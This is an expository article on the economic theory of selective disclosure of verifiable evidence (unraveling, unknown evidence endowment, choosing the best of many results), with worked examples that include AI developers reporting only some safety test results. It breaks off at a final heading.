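# Selective disclosure of favorable evidence when the sender holds many results

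## Why would readers be expected to see through selective disclosure?

Selective disclosure is the practice of publishing the true results that favor one's case and withholding the rest. A reader who takes the published results for the whole record, or for a fair sample of it, can end up badly wrong. Economists have modeled the practice since around 1980, at first for sellers who know more about a product than buyers do and for managers who know more about a firm than investors do. The same problem arises wherever one party runs the tests and another has to judge from the reported results, as with drug companies' trials and, more recently, AI developers' safety tests.

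Suppose an AI developer runs forty safety tests on a new model and publishes accurate results for only five, all of which the model passed. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a fuller template for the documents in which developers describe their models. It concedes that developers have an incentive to look good and may disclose selectively, and treats this as a problem for any governance that relies on self-reported information.

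In the theory, the developer is the sender, who holds the evidence and wants a favorable judgment. The receiver is the customer or regulator who reads the results and makes that judgment. The results are verifiable evidence, meaning the sender can withhold them but not fake them.

A result should move the receiver's beliefs according to its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result if the model is safe divided by its probability if the model is unsafe. Under Bayes' rule, the receiver multiplies their prior odds that the model is safe by this ratio. Suppose a safe model passes any given test 80% of the time, an unsafe one passes 40% of the time, and the tests are independent. A pass then has a ratio of 2 and a failure has a ratio of one third. A receiver who starts at even odds and sees five passes ends up at odds of 32 to 1, or about 97% sure that the model is safe. In *Good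 News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) defined one observation as more favorable than another if every receiver, whatever their prior beliefs, would be more optimistic after seeing it. He proved that this holds exactly when the more favorable observation has higher likelihood ratios.

The 97% is correct if the developer ran only those five tests, or drew the five at random. A receiver who knows what the developer wants has reason to wonder about missing tests. The field's founding result is that, under certain conditions, this suspicion alone is enough to make the developer disclose every result.

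### Unraveling

In a simple example, each sender takes a single test graded from A to D. The four grades are equally common and worth 4, 3, 2 and 1. Each sender wants the receiver to expect as high a grade as possible, and the receiver knows that every sender has a grade. If all senders stay silent, the receiver expects the average, 2.5.

The sender with an A is worth 4 but gets credit for only 2.5 if it stays silent, so it publishes. The remaining silent senders have a B or worse, and their average falls to 2. The B sender already stood to gain from publishing and now gains more, so it publishes too. The C sender was at first better off silent, because it passed for a 2.5. Once A and B have published, the silent senders average only 1.5, so the C sender publishes to avoid being taken for something worse. Only D remains, and the receiver, who can follow this reasoning, takes silence to mean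 a D. Economists call this chain unraveling.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the argument with boxes of apples. A box holds between zero and a hundred apples, the seller knows how many, and the law forbids lying but not vagueness. If the seller writes "at least six apples" on the label, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a box with no label is empty. Grossman's general proof is similar. Whenever sellers of two different qualities make the same statement, buyers pay a price between what the two products are worth, so the better seller would earn more by stating its quality exactly.

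Milgrom reached the same conclusion using an argument about averages. A sender can always reveal its full record, so it never accepts a judgment worse than that record would earn. Receivers who update correctly are right on average. Since no sender is judged below its record, and the average judgment matches the average record, no sender can be judged above its record either.

The result is striking because the receiver needs so little help. Grossman deliberately chose a hard case for honesty, in which a monopolist sells to customers who have never dealt with it and never will again. The customers still infer the truth by reasoning about what a better seller would have said. In his model, a duty to disclose therefore adds nothing to a law against lying. Grossman took this as an answer to the argument that disclosure should be mandatory because sellers hide facts they could reveal at no cost.

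### What the argument needs

If unraveling held everywhere, the developer with forty tests would have nothing to gain from publishing five. The argument needs at least these conditions:

1. The receiver knows that the result exists.
2. Disclosure costs the sender nothing.
3. The sender can prove everything it knows.
4. The receiver draws the right conclusion from silence, and the sender expects this.

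The assumption that readers know a result exists is easy to overlook because both founding papers build it into the set-up. Grossman notes that buyers know the seller knows how many apples are in the box. Milgrom is more explicit about how strong this assumption is, since his buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know". The assumption is reasonable for a box of apples but usually not for a company's internal tests, and most of the later theory of selective disclosure comes from dropping it.

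Costs stop the chain more simply. If publishing reduces the sender's gain by 0.7 of a grade, the A and B senders still publish, but the C sender stays silent with D, because silence gets 1.5 and publishing would net only 1.3. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), Kartik, Lee and Suen trace this point to work by Jovanovic and Verrecchia in the early 1980s. They give the legal work of sorting and redacting documents and the risk of informing competitors as examples of such costs. How large a cost has to be depends on how far apart neighboring senders are. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), senders hold accurate observations of something that changes over time, and differ only in how old their observations are. An old observation is worth hardly more than a slightly older one, so any cost of certifying age leaves the oldest observations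 uncertified.

Senders can also be penalized for withholding information. Kartik and colleagues cite Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over eleven years. A sender that expects such a fine has a reason to publish bad news it would otherwise withhold.

Senders are unable to prove what they know more often than the apple example implies. Grossman mentions a doctor who may know that he is the best there is but has no affordable way to show it to a patient. His remedy is a warranty, in which the doctor conveys his skill by agreeing to pay if the illness returns. Test results have a milder form of this problem, since each is a noisy sign of the truth and a sender may know more about its product than any set of results can establish.

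A receiver who assumes a silent sender is average will rate both C and D at 2.5, so neither has a reason to publish. Whether real people are that trusting is a question for experiments.

Later work has found two further conditions that the early models took for granted. The first is that the sender must gain from being known for what it is. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, describe a buyer who could prove how much she values a good but doesn't want to, because the seller would then charge her exactly that much. The second is that the receiver must be able to respond by degrees. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, show what happens when the receiver has only a few options. In a simplified version of their example, quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a buyer buys only if she expects it to be at least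 three quarters. A seller who proves only that quality is at least one half raises her expectation to exactly three quarters and makes the sale. Sellers in the top quarter have no reason to prove more, since they sell anyway, and those between one half and three quarters sell to a buyer who would have refused had she known their quality. Full disclosure is still a possible outcome of that game, but not the only one. A regulator who can only approve or refuse is in much the same position as this buyer.

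### When the sender may have nothing to show

The most influential revision of the model drops the assumption that the receiver knows the result exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that the manager may not have the information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this idea. Investors who hear nothing cannot tell whether the manager has no information or is withholding bad news, so disclosure stays partial.

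In another version of the graded test, only 40 of the 80 senders ran it. Ten got an A, ten a B, ten a C and ten a D. The other 40 have no result and cannot prove it. The receiver knows these proportions but not which sender is in which group, and expects a sender without a result to be average, worth 2.5.

Suppose the C and D senders stay silent. The silent group then has 60 senders: 40 worth 2.5 on average, ten worth 2 and ten worth 1. Their average is about 2.17. A C sender would get 2 by publishing and 2.17 by staying silent, so it stays silent, and so does a D sender. A B sender gets 3 by publishing, so it publishes. No sender would gain by switching, so the chain stops halfway.

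In general terms, the value of silence is

[(1 − p) × m + p × F × h] ÷ [1 − p + p × F]

where p is the chance that a sender holds a result, m the average over all senders, F the share of results that senders hide, and h the average of what they hide. Kartik and colleagues give the formula for a receiver who is judging the probability of a single fact, and it carries over to grades directly. The table applies it to each group that might stay silent.

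| Grades that stay silent | Value of silence if every sender has a result | Value of silence if half do |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| B, C, D | 2.00 | 2.29 |
| C, D | 1.50 | 2.17 |
| D only | 1.00 | 2.20 |

In the right-hand column, silence is worth least in the stable arrangement, where C and D stay silent. Kartik and colleagues prove that without costs the equilibrium always minimizes the value of silence. The receiver's skepticism, its downward correction for what the sender may have withheld, is therefore as severe as the facts allow, but the receiver still values the D sender at more than twice its worth. The forty senders who truly have nothing drop from 2.5 to 2.17, and their combined loss exactly equals what the C and D senders gain. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) describes the mechanism as imitation, in which senders with poor evidence copy better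 senders who have none.

More testing makes hiding harder if receivers know about it. If 90% of the 80 senders hold a result, eight have none and there are 18 of each grade. If only the D senders and the eight without results stayed silent, silence would be worth about 1.46, which is less than a C, so the C senders would publish. In this example, C senders start to publish once more than two thirds of senders hold a result, and full unraveling returns as that share approaches 100%.

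Outside news can also prompt a sender to disclose a hidden result. If the news lowers the value of silence to 1.8, the C sender will disclose its grade of 2. Jung and Kwon observe that such a disclosure can reveal earlier withholding, since a manager who answers bad news with information showing that things are less bad than feared may have had that information all along.

### Concealment and selection

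In every example so far, the sender has at most one result and can mislead only by saying nothing. The developer with forty tests instead shows many results but chooses which ones. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, use two numbers to distinguish concealment from selection. N is the number of results the sender holds, and K is the largest number it can or must show. Concealment means showing fewer results than the sender could, while selection means choosing which results to show from a larger pool.

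When K equals N, as when a sender has five results and room for five, the sender can hide a bad result only by leaving its slot empty. When N is much larger than K, the sender can fill every slot with good news. The limit may come from the space in a newspaper, the length of an advertisement, or how much a reader will sit through. In the developer's case N is 40, and if a summary has room for five results, K is 5. The developer can fill all five slots, so a receiver who looks for suspicious gaps will find none.

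For this reason, a sender that shows something can mislead more easily than one that stays silent. Silence at least leads the receiver to ask why, and in the table it is never worth more than 2.5, so the worst sender can pass for average at best. Selected results can make an unsafe model look much better than average. With the pass rates used earlier, an unsafe model would on average pass 16 of forty tests and fail 24. A receiver who saw all forty of those results would put the odds against its being safe at more than four million to one. A receiver who saw only five of the passes and took them for the whole record would put the odds at 32 to 1 in favor of its being safe.

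A receiver who knew that the developer ran forty tests and would choose passes to publish could correct for this. An unsafe model gets fewer than five passes in forty tests only about three times in 100,000, and a safe one practically never does. Both kinds of model are therefore almost equally likely to yield the five published results, so the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1 and the publication should barely change the receiver's beliefs. But the correction depends on N, the number of tests run, which the published results don't reveal. The same five passes have a likelihood ratio of 32 if the developer ran five tests and about 1 if it ran forty.

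Dye's model does not help with this. As Antić and Pei point out in *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026), any disclosure in that model proves that the sender is hiding nothing, because the sender could have had only one result. When a sender may hold any number of results, disclosure no longer proves this, and better-informed senders can stop being reassuring. In Antić and Pei's model, people inherit evidence from a predecessor, add a piece of their own and choose what to pass on. As evidence is passed on more reliably, they disclose more selectively, until only the most favorable kind still circulates. Each additional good item a sender shows also leads the receiver to expect another run of hidden bad ones, so only the strongest items are worth showing.

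Farina and colleagues assume that both sides know N, the number of results the sender holds, to keep their experiment clean, but they note that outside the laboratory often only the sender knows it. In 1981, Milgrom suggested treating N as a random quantity that the buyer cannot verify. He called this approach promising but did not explore it. He instead solved the case of a buyer who knows N but can take in only a few of the salesman's results.

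## What does a good result prove when it is the best of a known number?

A receiver who knows how many results the sender holds can calculate how strong the best one is as evidence. In the case Milgrom solved, a salesman on commission chooses which of his N results to present, up to a limit of K, and the buyer must decide what to infer from his choice.

### Why the sender shows its best results

Milgrom found that for any N and K there is an equilibrium in which the sender shows its K most favorable results. Farina and colleagues call this equilibrium maximally selective. In an equilibrium, neither the sender, who chooses the results, nor the receiver, who interprets them, would gain by changing its approach alone.

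Suppose the receiver assumes that every hidden result is no better than the worst result on display. A sender has the grades A, B, B, C and D and room to show two. If it shows A and B, the receiver concludes that the other three are B or lower. Showing A and C would hurt the sender twice, because the receiver would see a worse grade and would also conclude that the other three are C or lower. The sender therefore shows A and B. Every sender reasons this way, so the receiver's assumption is correct. A sender that shows fewer results than it has room for does no better, because the receiver counts each empty slot as the lowest grade.

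Farina and colleagues needed a new proof because their version differs from Milgrom's in three ways. The senders know the truth about the product as well as the test results, grades come in steps, so ties are common, and the receiver doesn't learn which test a grade came from. The proof sorts each sender's grades from best to worst and shows that the sorted grades and the truth tend to be high together. A 1982 theorem about auctions by Milgrom and Robert Weber then implies that the receiver's estimate never falls when a disclosed grade improves.

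In one of the other equilibria, no sender discloses anything, because the receiver would take any disclosed grade, even an A, as a sign of a bad product. That belief is strange, but nothing contradicts it, since no sender ever discloses and bad products do sometimes get an A. In the simplest disclosure models, the best sender could rule out this equilibrium by proving that its product is good, but here no set of grades can prove that.

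In another equilibrium, senders with bad products show their As more often than senders with good products do, by exactly enough to make the grades useless as evidence. Suppose each sender has two results and can show one, and each result is either an A or a B, with As making up 45% of results for good products and 10% for bad ones. A bad sender who has an A would then have to show it about 3.7 times as often as a good sender who has one.

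Farina and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the receiver respond more favorably to a better set of grades. Every sender then wants to show the best set it has, and only the maximally selective outcome remains. The requirement is mild, and the average responses of their laboratory subjects met it in 90% of comparisons.

### What an A is worth

The grades in their experiment can serve as an example. Half of all products are good. A good product gets an A on 45% of tests, a B on 25%, a C on 20% and a D on 10%. A bad product has the same percentages in reverse, so it gets an A on 10% and a D on 45%. The sender can show one grade (K = 1) and shows its best.

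The sender can show an A whenever at least one of its N results is an A. If each result is an A with probability p, the chance that none of them is an A is (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With one test, the chance of an A is 45% for a good product and 10% for a bad one. A receiver who sees an A should therefore be 82% sure that the product is good, since 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82. With ten tests, the chance of at least one A is 99.7% for a good product and 65% for a bad one, so the receiver should be only 60% sure. With fifty tests, even a bad product almost always yields an A, and the receiver is back at 50%. The table gives the chance that the product is good for each grade the sender might show.

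| Best grade | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 60% | 50% |
| B | 56% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| C | 44% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| D | 18% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The row for B changes the most. A single B is mildly good news, since good products get it slightly more often than bad ones. But a B as the best of ten is close to proof of a bad product, because a good product goes ten tests without an A about once in 400 times, while a bad one does so about a third of the time. A receiver who knows N should therefore discount an A and treat anything lower as a serious warning.

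### Ignorance rather than deception

A receiver who follows this table is right on average. With ten tests, about 82% of senders show an A, and 60% of those senders have good products, as the receiver believes. A receiver who mistook the best of ten results for a single random one would be 82% sure that the product was good after seeing an A, and so would usually be too optimistic.

Even the correct receiver loses information, though. With one test, their average confidence is 61% when the product is good and 39% when it is bad. With fifty tests, both averages are within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, which helps senders with bad products as much as it hurts senders with good ones. The receiver is no more deceived than before but can hardly distinguish good products from bad ones.

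This matters when the receiver has to act. Suppose a buyer buys only if she is at least 75% sure that the product is good. When each seller has one result, an A persuades her, and she buys 45% of the good products and 10% of the bad ones. When each seller has ten results and shows the best, no result persuades her, so she misses the good products she would have bought and the sellers lose all their sales.

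In one model from *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017), a researcher tries a treatment on one patient in Milan and one in Copenhagen, and reports only the better outcome. An evaluator who knows this must decide whether the treatment's average benefit across the two cities justifies its cost. In the paper's symmetric example, the best possible outcome implies an expected benefit of 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1, if the researcher ran a single test, but only about 0.71 if the researcher picked the better of two. If the cost lies between those figures, the evaluator would accept the treatment after a very good result from a single test, but refuses it whatever the researcher reports when the result is the better of two. The paper calls this kind of outcome a credibility crisis.

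The researcher and the evaluator would both be better off if the researcher could commit to running only one test. A promise isn't enough, because once the evaluator believes it, the researcher gains by secretly running a second test.

In their model, selection can also help the evaluator. If the better of the two outcomes is the worst possible one, the treatment did nothing in either city, and the expected benefit falls to zero. The same outcome from a single test would have left it at 0.25. An evaluator whose cost is below 0.25 would therefore accept after any single test, but would refuse after this selected result. Because selection weakens good news and strengthens bad news, its effect on a receiver depends partly on which kind of news would change their decision.

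### Showing more and holding more

Farina and colleagues measure informativeness by the correlation between the truth and the receiver's judgment. It is 1 if the receiver always learns the truth and 0 if they learn nothing. For the grades above, their theory predicts these values:

| Results shown | N = K | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| K = 3 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.24 |

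Raising K with N fixed always helps a receiver who updates correctly. Someone who sees the best three results also sees the best one, and could ignore the other two if they were useless. More testing also helps when the sender shows everything, which is why the first column rises from 0.48 to 0.70.

Raising N while K stays fixed, however, eventually reduces informativeness to zero if there is a limited number of possible grades and good and bad products can both get all of them. This is because every sender eventually has K top grades to show. Informativeness may rise before it falls, as it does in the row for K = 3. The same happens for K = 1, although the row doesn't show the rise. The correlation climbs to about 0.59 at N = 4 before dropping to 0.45 at N = 10.

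Farina and colleagues attribute this pattern to two opposing effects. With more results to choose from, more senders with bad products find an A and look like senders with good ones (the imitation effect). But failing to find an A also becomes stronger evidence of a bad product (the revelation effect).

Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, studied a sender who can verifiably disclose only part of what it knows. The two effects are easiest to see in their setting, where every result is a success or a failure and the sender shows just one. Suppose a good product succeeds in 30% of tests and a bad one in 5%, and the prior odds are again even.

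| N | Chance of a good product after a success | Chance after no success | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 42% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 79% | 18% | 0.61 |
| 50 | 52% | under 0.1% | 0.20 |

With one test, the receiver learns little from a failure, because most good products fail too. With five tests, a good product succeeds at least once 83% of the time and a bad one 23% of the time. A success is slightly weaker evidence that the product is good, but the absence of any success is much stronger evidence that it is bad, so the receiver gains overall. With fifty tests, the absence of any success is almost conclusive, but the receiver rarely sees it, because only 8% of bad products fail every test.

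The same reasoning explains why three grades picked from ten are worth more than three grades that make up the whole record. A product with three As from three tests is 99% likely to be good, but only 9% of good products get three As, so the receiver seldom sees such clear evidence. With ten tests, 90% of good products get three As and only 7% of bad ones do. Three As then make the receiver only about 93% sure that a product is good, but the receiver can sort most products correctly. With fifty tests, 89% of bad products also get three As, which removes the advantage of picking from a larger set.

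Extra tests therefore help the receiver as long as a bad product is unlikely to get a top result. With the pass rates of the earlier safety tests, 80% and 40%, even a bad product can pass easily. The correlation for a single selected result is 0.41 with one test, 0.40 with two, 0.33 with three and 0.20 with five, so the receiver is worse off from the second test on. Fishman and Hagerty accordingly show only that limiting the sender's choice of what to disclose can make disclosure more informative under certain circumstances.

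### Measurements without a top grade

Informativeness falls to zero in these examples because every sender eventually obtains the best grade. Many results, such as the measured size of a drug's effect, have no highest possible value. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) examines results that can take any value on a continuous scale. In its main case, each result equals the truth plus random noise, and the sender shows the highest of N. A larger N can then make the receiver steadily better informed.

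If the noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of ten results is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the truth. A receiver who knows N can subtract this excess, so it doesn't mislead them. Their remaining error depends on how much the best result varies around its own average. The table gives that spread as a percentage of the spread of a single random result.

| Distribution of the noise | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
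|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 59% | 43% |
| Logistic | 100% | 73% | 71% |
| Gumbel | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Exponential | 100% | 124% | 128% |

The logistic distribution looks like a bell curve with thicker tails. The Gumbel distribution has a longer tail at the top. The exponential has a lowest possible value and an even thicker upper tail than the Gumbel. When the upper tail is thin, very high results are so rare that the best of many tests tends to land in nearly the same place each time, so the receiver can infer the truth from it more precisely. When the tail is thick, the best result may be slightly or far above the rest, and the receiver cannot tell how much of it is due to luck.

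The Gumbel distribution is the exact boundary between noise for which selection helps the receiver and noise for which it harms them. Let F(x) be the probability that the noise is below x. The highest of N independent results is below x only if all of them are, which has probability F(x)^N. For Gumbel noise, F(x) is exp(−exp(−x)), and raising it to the power N shifts the curve right by log N without changing its shape. The receiver subtracts log N and is exactly as well informed as by a single unselected result. In general, Di Tillio and colleagues proved that, when K is 1, selection helps every receiver in a broad class of decision problems if log(−log F(x)) curves downward, and harms every one of them if it curves upward. For the Gumbel distribution it is a straight line. They also give a slightly stricter condition for larger values of K.

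One way to compare a selected result with a random one is to hold one kind of error fixed and measure the other. Suppose a good product scores one standard deviation higher than a bad one, and the buyer sets her threshold in each case so that she accepts 20% of bad products. With normal noise, she accepts 56% of good products if she sees one random result and 82% if she sees the best of ten. With exponential noise, seeing the best of ten instead of a random result lowers the share from 54% to 46%.

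Selecting the best result and selecting the worst result cannot both be harmful in this sense. Suppose someone draws two results, flips a coin to decide whether to show the higher or the lower, and doesn't say which it is. The receiver then sees an ordinary random result. Telling them whether it is the higher or the lower can only help, so at least one kind of selection must do no harm. If the noise is symmetric, the two kinds are mirror images, so showing the best result cannot harm every receiver.

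Selection may still harm some buyers. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in the working-paper version of *Strategic Sample Selection*, use the example of noise that is equally likely to take any value within fixed limits. If the limits are 0 and 1 and a good product scores half a point more than a bad one, any score above 1 proves that the product is good, and any score below 0.5 proves that it is bad. A good product scores above 1 half the time on a single test and three quarters of the time on the better of two, so selection helps a buyer who insists on never accepting a bad product. A bad product scores below 0.5 half the time on a single test but only a quarter of the time on the better of two, so selection hurts a buyer who insists on never rejecting a good one, whereas in the graded example it hurt the demanding buyer.

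The contrast with graded results is greatest when N is very large. With normal noise, a single result chosen from an unlimited number of tests would in theory reveal the truth completely, whereas an A chosen from an unlimited number of tests reveals nothing. Di Tillio and colleagues warn in the working paper that the approach to full information is extremely slow. In the table, going from ten tests to a hundred reduces the spread only from 59% to 43%. With logistic noise, the spread never falls much below 71%.

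The two theories give different results because their scales differ at the top. With grades, a bad product can get the same A as a good one, and with enough tests it will. In the continuous model, a good product's best score stays ahead of a bad product's however many tests the sender runs. This holds even for noise with fixed limits, because the highest attainable score is half a point higher for the good product. A score out of 100 is effectively continuous while most products score in the middle of the range, but it behaves like a grade once good and bad products can both reach 100.

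The favorable results also require the receiver to know N. With Gumbel noise, a receiver who mistakes the best of ten results for a single random result overestimates the product by log 10, or 2.3 units, which is about 1.8 standard deviations. A receiver who assumes a result is the best of ten, when the sender ran only one test, underestimates the product by the same amount. Senders therefore have to run the extra tests to avoid being underrated, although the receiver learns nothing from them, a situation Di Tillio and colleagues call a pure rat race.

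## What can a reader infer when the number of results is unknown?

Readers seldom know how many results a sender holds. Suppose that half of all senders ran one test and half ran ten, and that readers cannot tell the two groups apart. Each sender can show only one grade. As before, half of all products are good. Good products get an A on 45% of tests and bad ones on 10%.

If every sender with an A shows it, receivers see an A for 72.4% of good products and 37.6% of bad ones. A receiver who sees an A should then be 66% sure that the product is good, since 0.724 ÷ (0.724 + 0.376) = 0.66. That figure is right on average but wrong for every individual sender. It is too low for a sender who ran one test, where the probability is 82%, and too high for a sender who ran ten, where it is only 60%.

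The A is also evidence about N. Ten-test senders can show an A 82% of the time and one-test senders only 27.5% of the time, so seeing an A raises the chance that the sender ran ten tests from 50% to 75%. Ten-test senders therefore weaken the evidence from an A by more than their share of senders would suggest. If only one sender in ten ran ten tests, that group would still supply a quarter of all the As, and the probability inferred from an A would be 76% instead of 82%.

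The buyer who insists on being 75% sure now buys nothing, although she would buy from a one-test seller with an A if she could recognize one. A buyer who insists on being 62% sure buys from every seller with an A, including ten-test sellers she would refuse if she knew how many tests they had run.

The table shows what each grade would be worth if every sender showed its best.

| Best grade | N = 1 | N = 10 | N is 1 or 10, receiver can't tell |
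|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 60% | 66% |
| B | 56% | 0.8% | 33% |
| C | 44% | under 0.1% | 42% |
| D | 18% | under 0.1% | 18% |

In the last column, a C is worth more than a B. Many Bs come from senders that got no A in ten tests, which is a very bad sign, while 94% of the Cs come from one-test senders. A ten-test sender whose best grade is a B would therefore rather show one of its Cs and pass for a sender with a single mediocre result. Maximally selective disclosure is an equilibrium for any known N, but not here. If about a quarter of these senders show a C instead, both grades are worth 36% and nobody gains by switching. Uncertainty about N can lead a sender to publish something other than its best result, even though it wants the highest judgment it can get.

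The receiver also learns less when they don't know each sender's N. In this example, informativeness is 0.37 instead of 0.47.

### Why a sender cannot prove that it has shown everything

The one-test sender would like to prove that it ran only one test, but it can't, because verifiable evidence can establish that a result exists but not that there are no others. It can only show its one result, and the ten-test sender also shows just one. The ten-test sender could prove that it ran ten tests by producing all ten results, but it doesn't want to.

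The difficulty disappears if the receiver knows the maximum number of tests the sender can run. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, consider a sender who runs tests privately, up to some maximum. If everyone knows that the maximum is ten, a sender can publish ten results and the receiver will know that nothing is missing. A sender who has one useful result and nothing more to learn can run nine uninformative tests and publish those results too. If only the sender knows the maximum, the receiver can't tell from ten published results whether there is an eleventh.

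Longer records do not solve the problem either. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, Jiang gives the example of a new hedge fund that trades with its own money before it accepts investors. When the fund opens, the manager publishes part of the trading record and can leave out a poor start. Investors don't know when trading began, so however many months they see, there may have been earlier ones.

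### Successes shown, failures withheld

Shin worked out the consequences in two models, from 1994 and 2003, in which the sender may hold any mixture of good and bad news. *Disclosure Risk and Price Drift* (Shin 2006) restates the 2003 model. A firm has a known number of projects, each of which succeeds with probability r. When the manager has to report, they have learned each project's outcome with probability θ. Investors don't know which outcomes the manager has learned. The manager can show any known outcome but cannot invent one.

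Suppose a manager has five projects, with r at 50% and θ at 60%, and knows of two successes and one failure. If investors believed that managers reported everything, a full report would lead them to expect three successes, the two reported plus an average of one from the two projects still open. Leaving out the failure would lead them to expect 3.5. The manager would therefore leave it out, so investors cannot keep believing that reports are complete.

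In the equilibrium that Shin considers most natural, the manager shows every success and no failure. He calls this sanitization. Investors then have to value the projects about which they have heard nothing. Out of 100 projects, 50 succeed, and managers know of 30 of those and report them. That leaves 70 unreported projects, of which 20 are successes, so each is worth 29%. In general, the chance that an unreported project is a success is

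(r − θr) ÷ (1 − θr)

Investors who see two successes from a manager with five projects, and no other results, now expect 2.86 successes in all. A manager who is hiding three failures knows the true figure is 2 and profits from the overestimate. A manager who has heard nothing about the other three projects would expect 3.5, but investors expect fewer because other managers would have hidden any failures.

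Investors grow more skeptical as θ rises. If managers know 90% of outcomes, an unreported project is worth only 9%, and as θ approaches 100%, investors treat every unreported project as a failure. They can do this because they know how many projects there are and can count the ones that go unreported. They also have no reason to discount a reported success, since a successful project is worth the same however many others fail. A receiver who sees an A has no list of tests to check it against, and has reason to discount it because an A is only a sign of quality.

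Shin (2003), in *Disclosures and Asset Returns*, derives the prediction that returns should vary more after a poor report than after a good one, which researchers could check against share prices. If a manager has five projects, reporting one success leaves four outcomes uncertain, while reporting four successes leaves only one.

Shin calls the complete suppression of failures a caricature of how managers use their discretion, and notes that the model has other, more complicated equilibria. Real senders sometimes publish bad results, and later theorists have disagreed about why.

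### Why a sender might publish bad results

*Strategic argumentation* (Dziuda, 2011) models an expert who holds a set of arguments, each favoring one of two options. The expert can reveal any of them but cannot prove that there are no more. Some experts are biased, and others are honest and report everything they have. In every equilibrium, the biased expert includes some arguments against the option they favor.

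The safety tests from the first section show why, with a safe model passing 80% of tests and an unsafe one 40%. Suppose readers give a model with five clean passes only a 60% chance of being safe, because most developers who publish such a record have hidden failures. If only honest developers published failures, readers would take a record of four passes and one failure at face value and give the model an 84% chance of being safe. Selective developers would then add a failure to their own reports, and as more of them did so, the mixed record would lose its advantage. Dziuda finds that the unfavorable arguments a biased expert reveals do not influence the decision maker.

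Gao (2024), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, reaches a similar result without honest senders. Her senders have so much data that chance doesn't affect its composition, and the receiver doesn't know how much each sender has. Her example is a company that wants to prove the quality of its rain-forecasting algorithm. The table shows the algorithm's record per 100 forecasts at each quality level.

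| Forecast and outcome | High quality | Medium quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted dry, stayed dry | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Predicted rain, rained | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Predicted rain, stayed dry | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Predicted dry, rained | 10 | 5 | 10 |

Suppose at first that quality is either high or low. A company with a low-quality algorithm and 150 forecasts has 60 correct dry forecasts, 30 correct rain forecasts, 45 false alarms and 15 missed rains. It can drop 10 of the correct rain forecasts, 35 of the false alarms and 5 of the missed rains. The remaining 100 forecasts, including 20 mistakes, exactly match the pattern of a high-quality algorithm.

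The company needs one and a half times as much data as a genuine high-quality sender, because correct dry forecasts are one and a half times as common in the high-quality record. More generally, the multiple is the largest ratio between the two columns. The receiver therefore looks at the size of the record as well as its pattern, and Gao calls the amount a sender must produce to earn a given judgment its burden of proof. If no company can have more than 1,000 forecasts, amounts near 500 are the most common, and high and low quality are equally likely, her formulas give these values:

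| Forecasts published | Chance of high quality |
|---|---|
| Up to 333 | 31% |
| 400 | 40% |
| 500 | 57% |
| 600 | 73% |
| 667 or more | 100% |

A company with a high-quality algorithm and 300 forecasts publishes all of them, mistakes included, and receives a rating of 31%, well below the receiver's starting point of 50%. A company with a low-quality algorithm and 900 forecasts publishes only a selected 600 and receives 73%. Selection helps senders with plenty of data at the expense of honest senders with little. The receiver can't detect the selection by examining the published numbers, because every record has the pattern of a real one. The receiver can correct for it only with some idea of how much data the sender should have. As that idea becomes more exact, the outcome approaches full disclosure.

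The receiver also has to know how well an ordinary algorithm would perform. If a low-quality algorithm might get 45 correct dry forecasts per 100 instead of 40, its owner would need only a third more data than a high-quality sender and could assemble a convincing record of 750. A record of 700 would then no longer prove high quality, as it does in the table. Gao points out that asking the company to test a standard algorithm alongside its own wouldn't help, because the company could drop some of those results as well.

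With only two levels of quality, the receiver would learn just as much from the number of correct dry forecasts alone, without the published mistakes. Gao notes that judgments are the same as under Shin's rule of showing only successes. This is also true when there are more levels of quality and a single ranking of results from most to least favorable.

The forecasting example with three levels has no such ranking, and there the mistakes matter. High-quality algorithms miss rain twice as often as medium ones, so a company with a medium algorithm needs twice as much data to copy the high-quality pattern. With the full 1,000 forecasts, the owner of a low-quality algorithm can imitate a high-quality record of 667 forecasts and the owner of a medium one only 500, so readers judge the low-quality algorithm more favorably. A sender that removed its missed rains to look better would make its record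 easier for owners of medium algorithms to match.

The hedge fund managers in Jiang's model also publish some early losses, although all the managers are strategic and could leave those losses out. If every manager whose record looked bad from any starting date published nothing, silence would suggest a terrible record, and a manager with only slightly more bad months than good would do better to publish everything. In equilibrium, some managers reveal more of the bad early months than they need to, and investors rate them no lower for it. When two starting dates look equally good, managers start no later than the earlier one, because a fund with a shorter history cannot publish a record that long.

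### Why only the best results might survive

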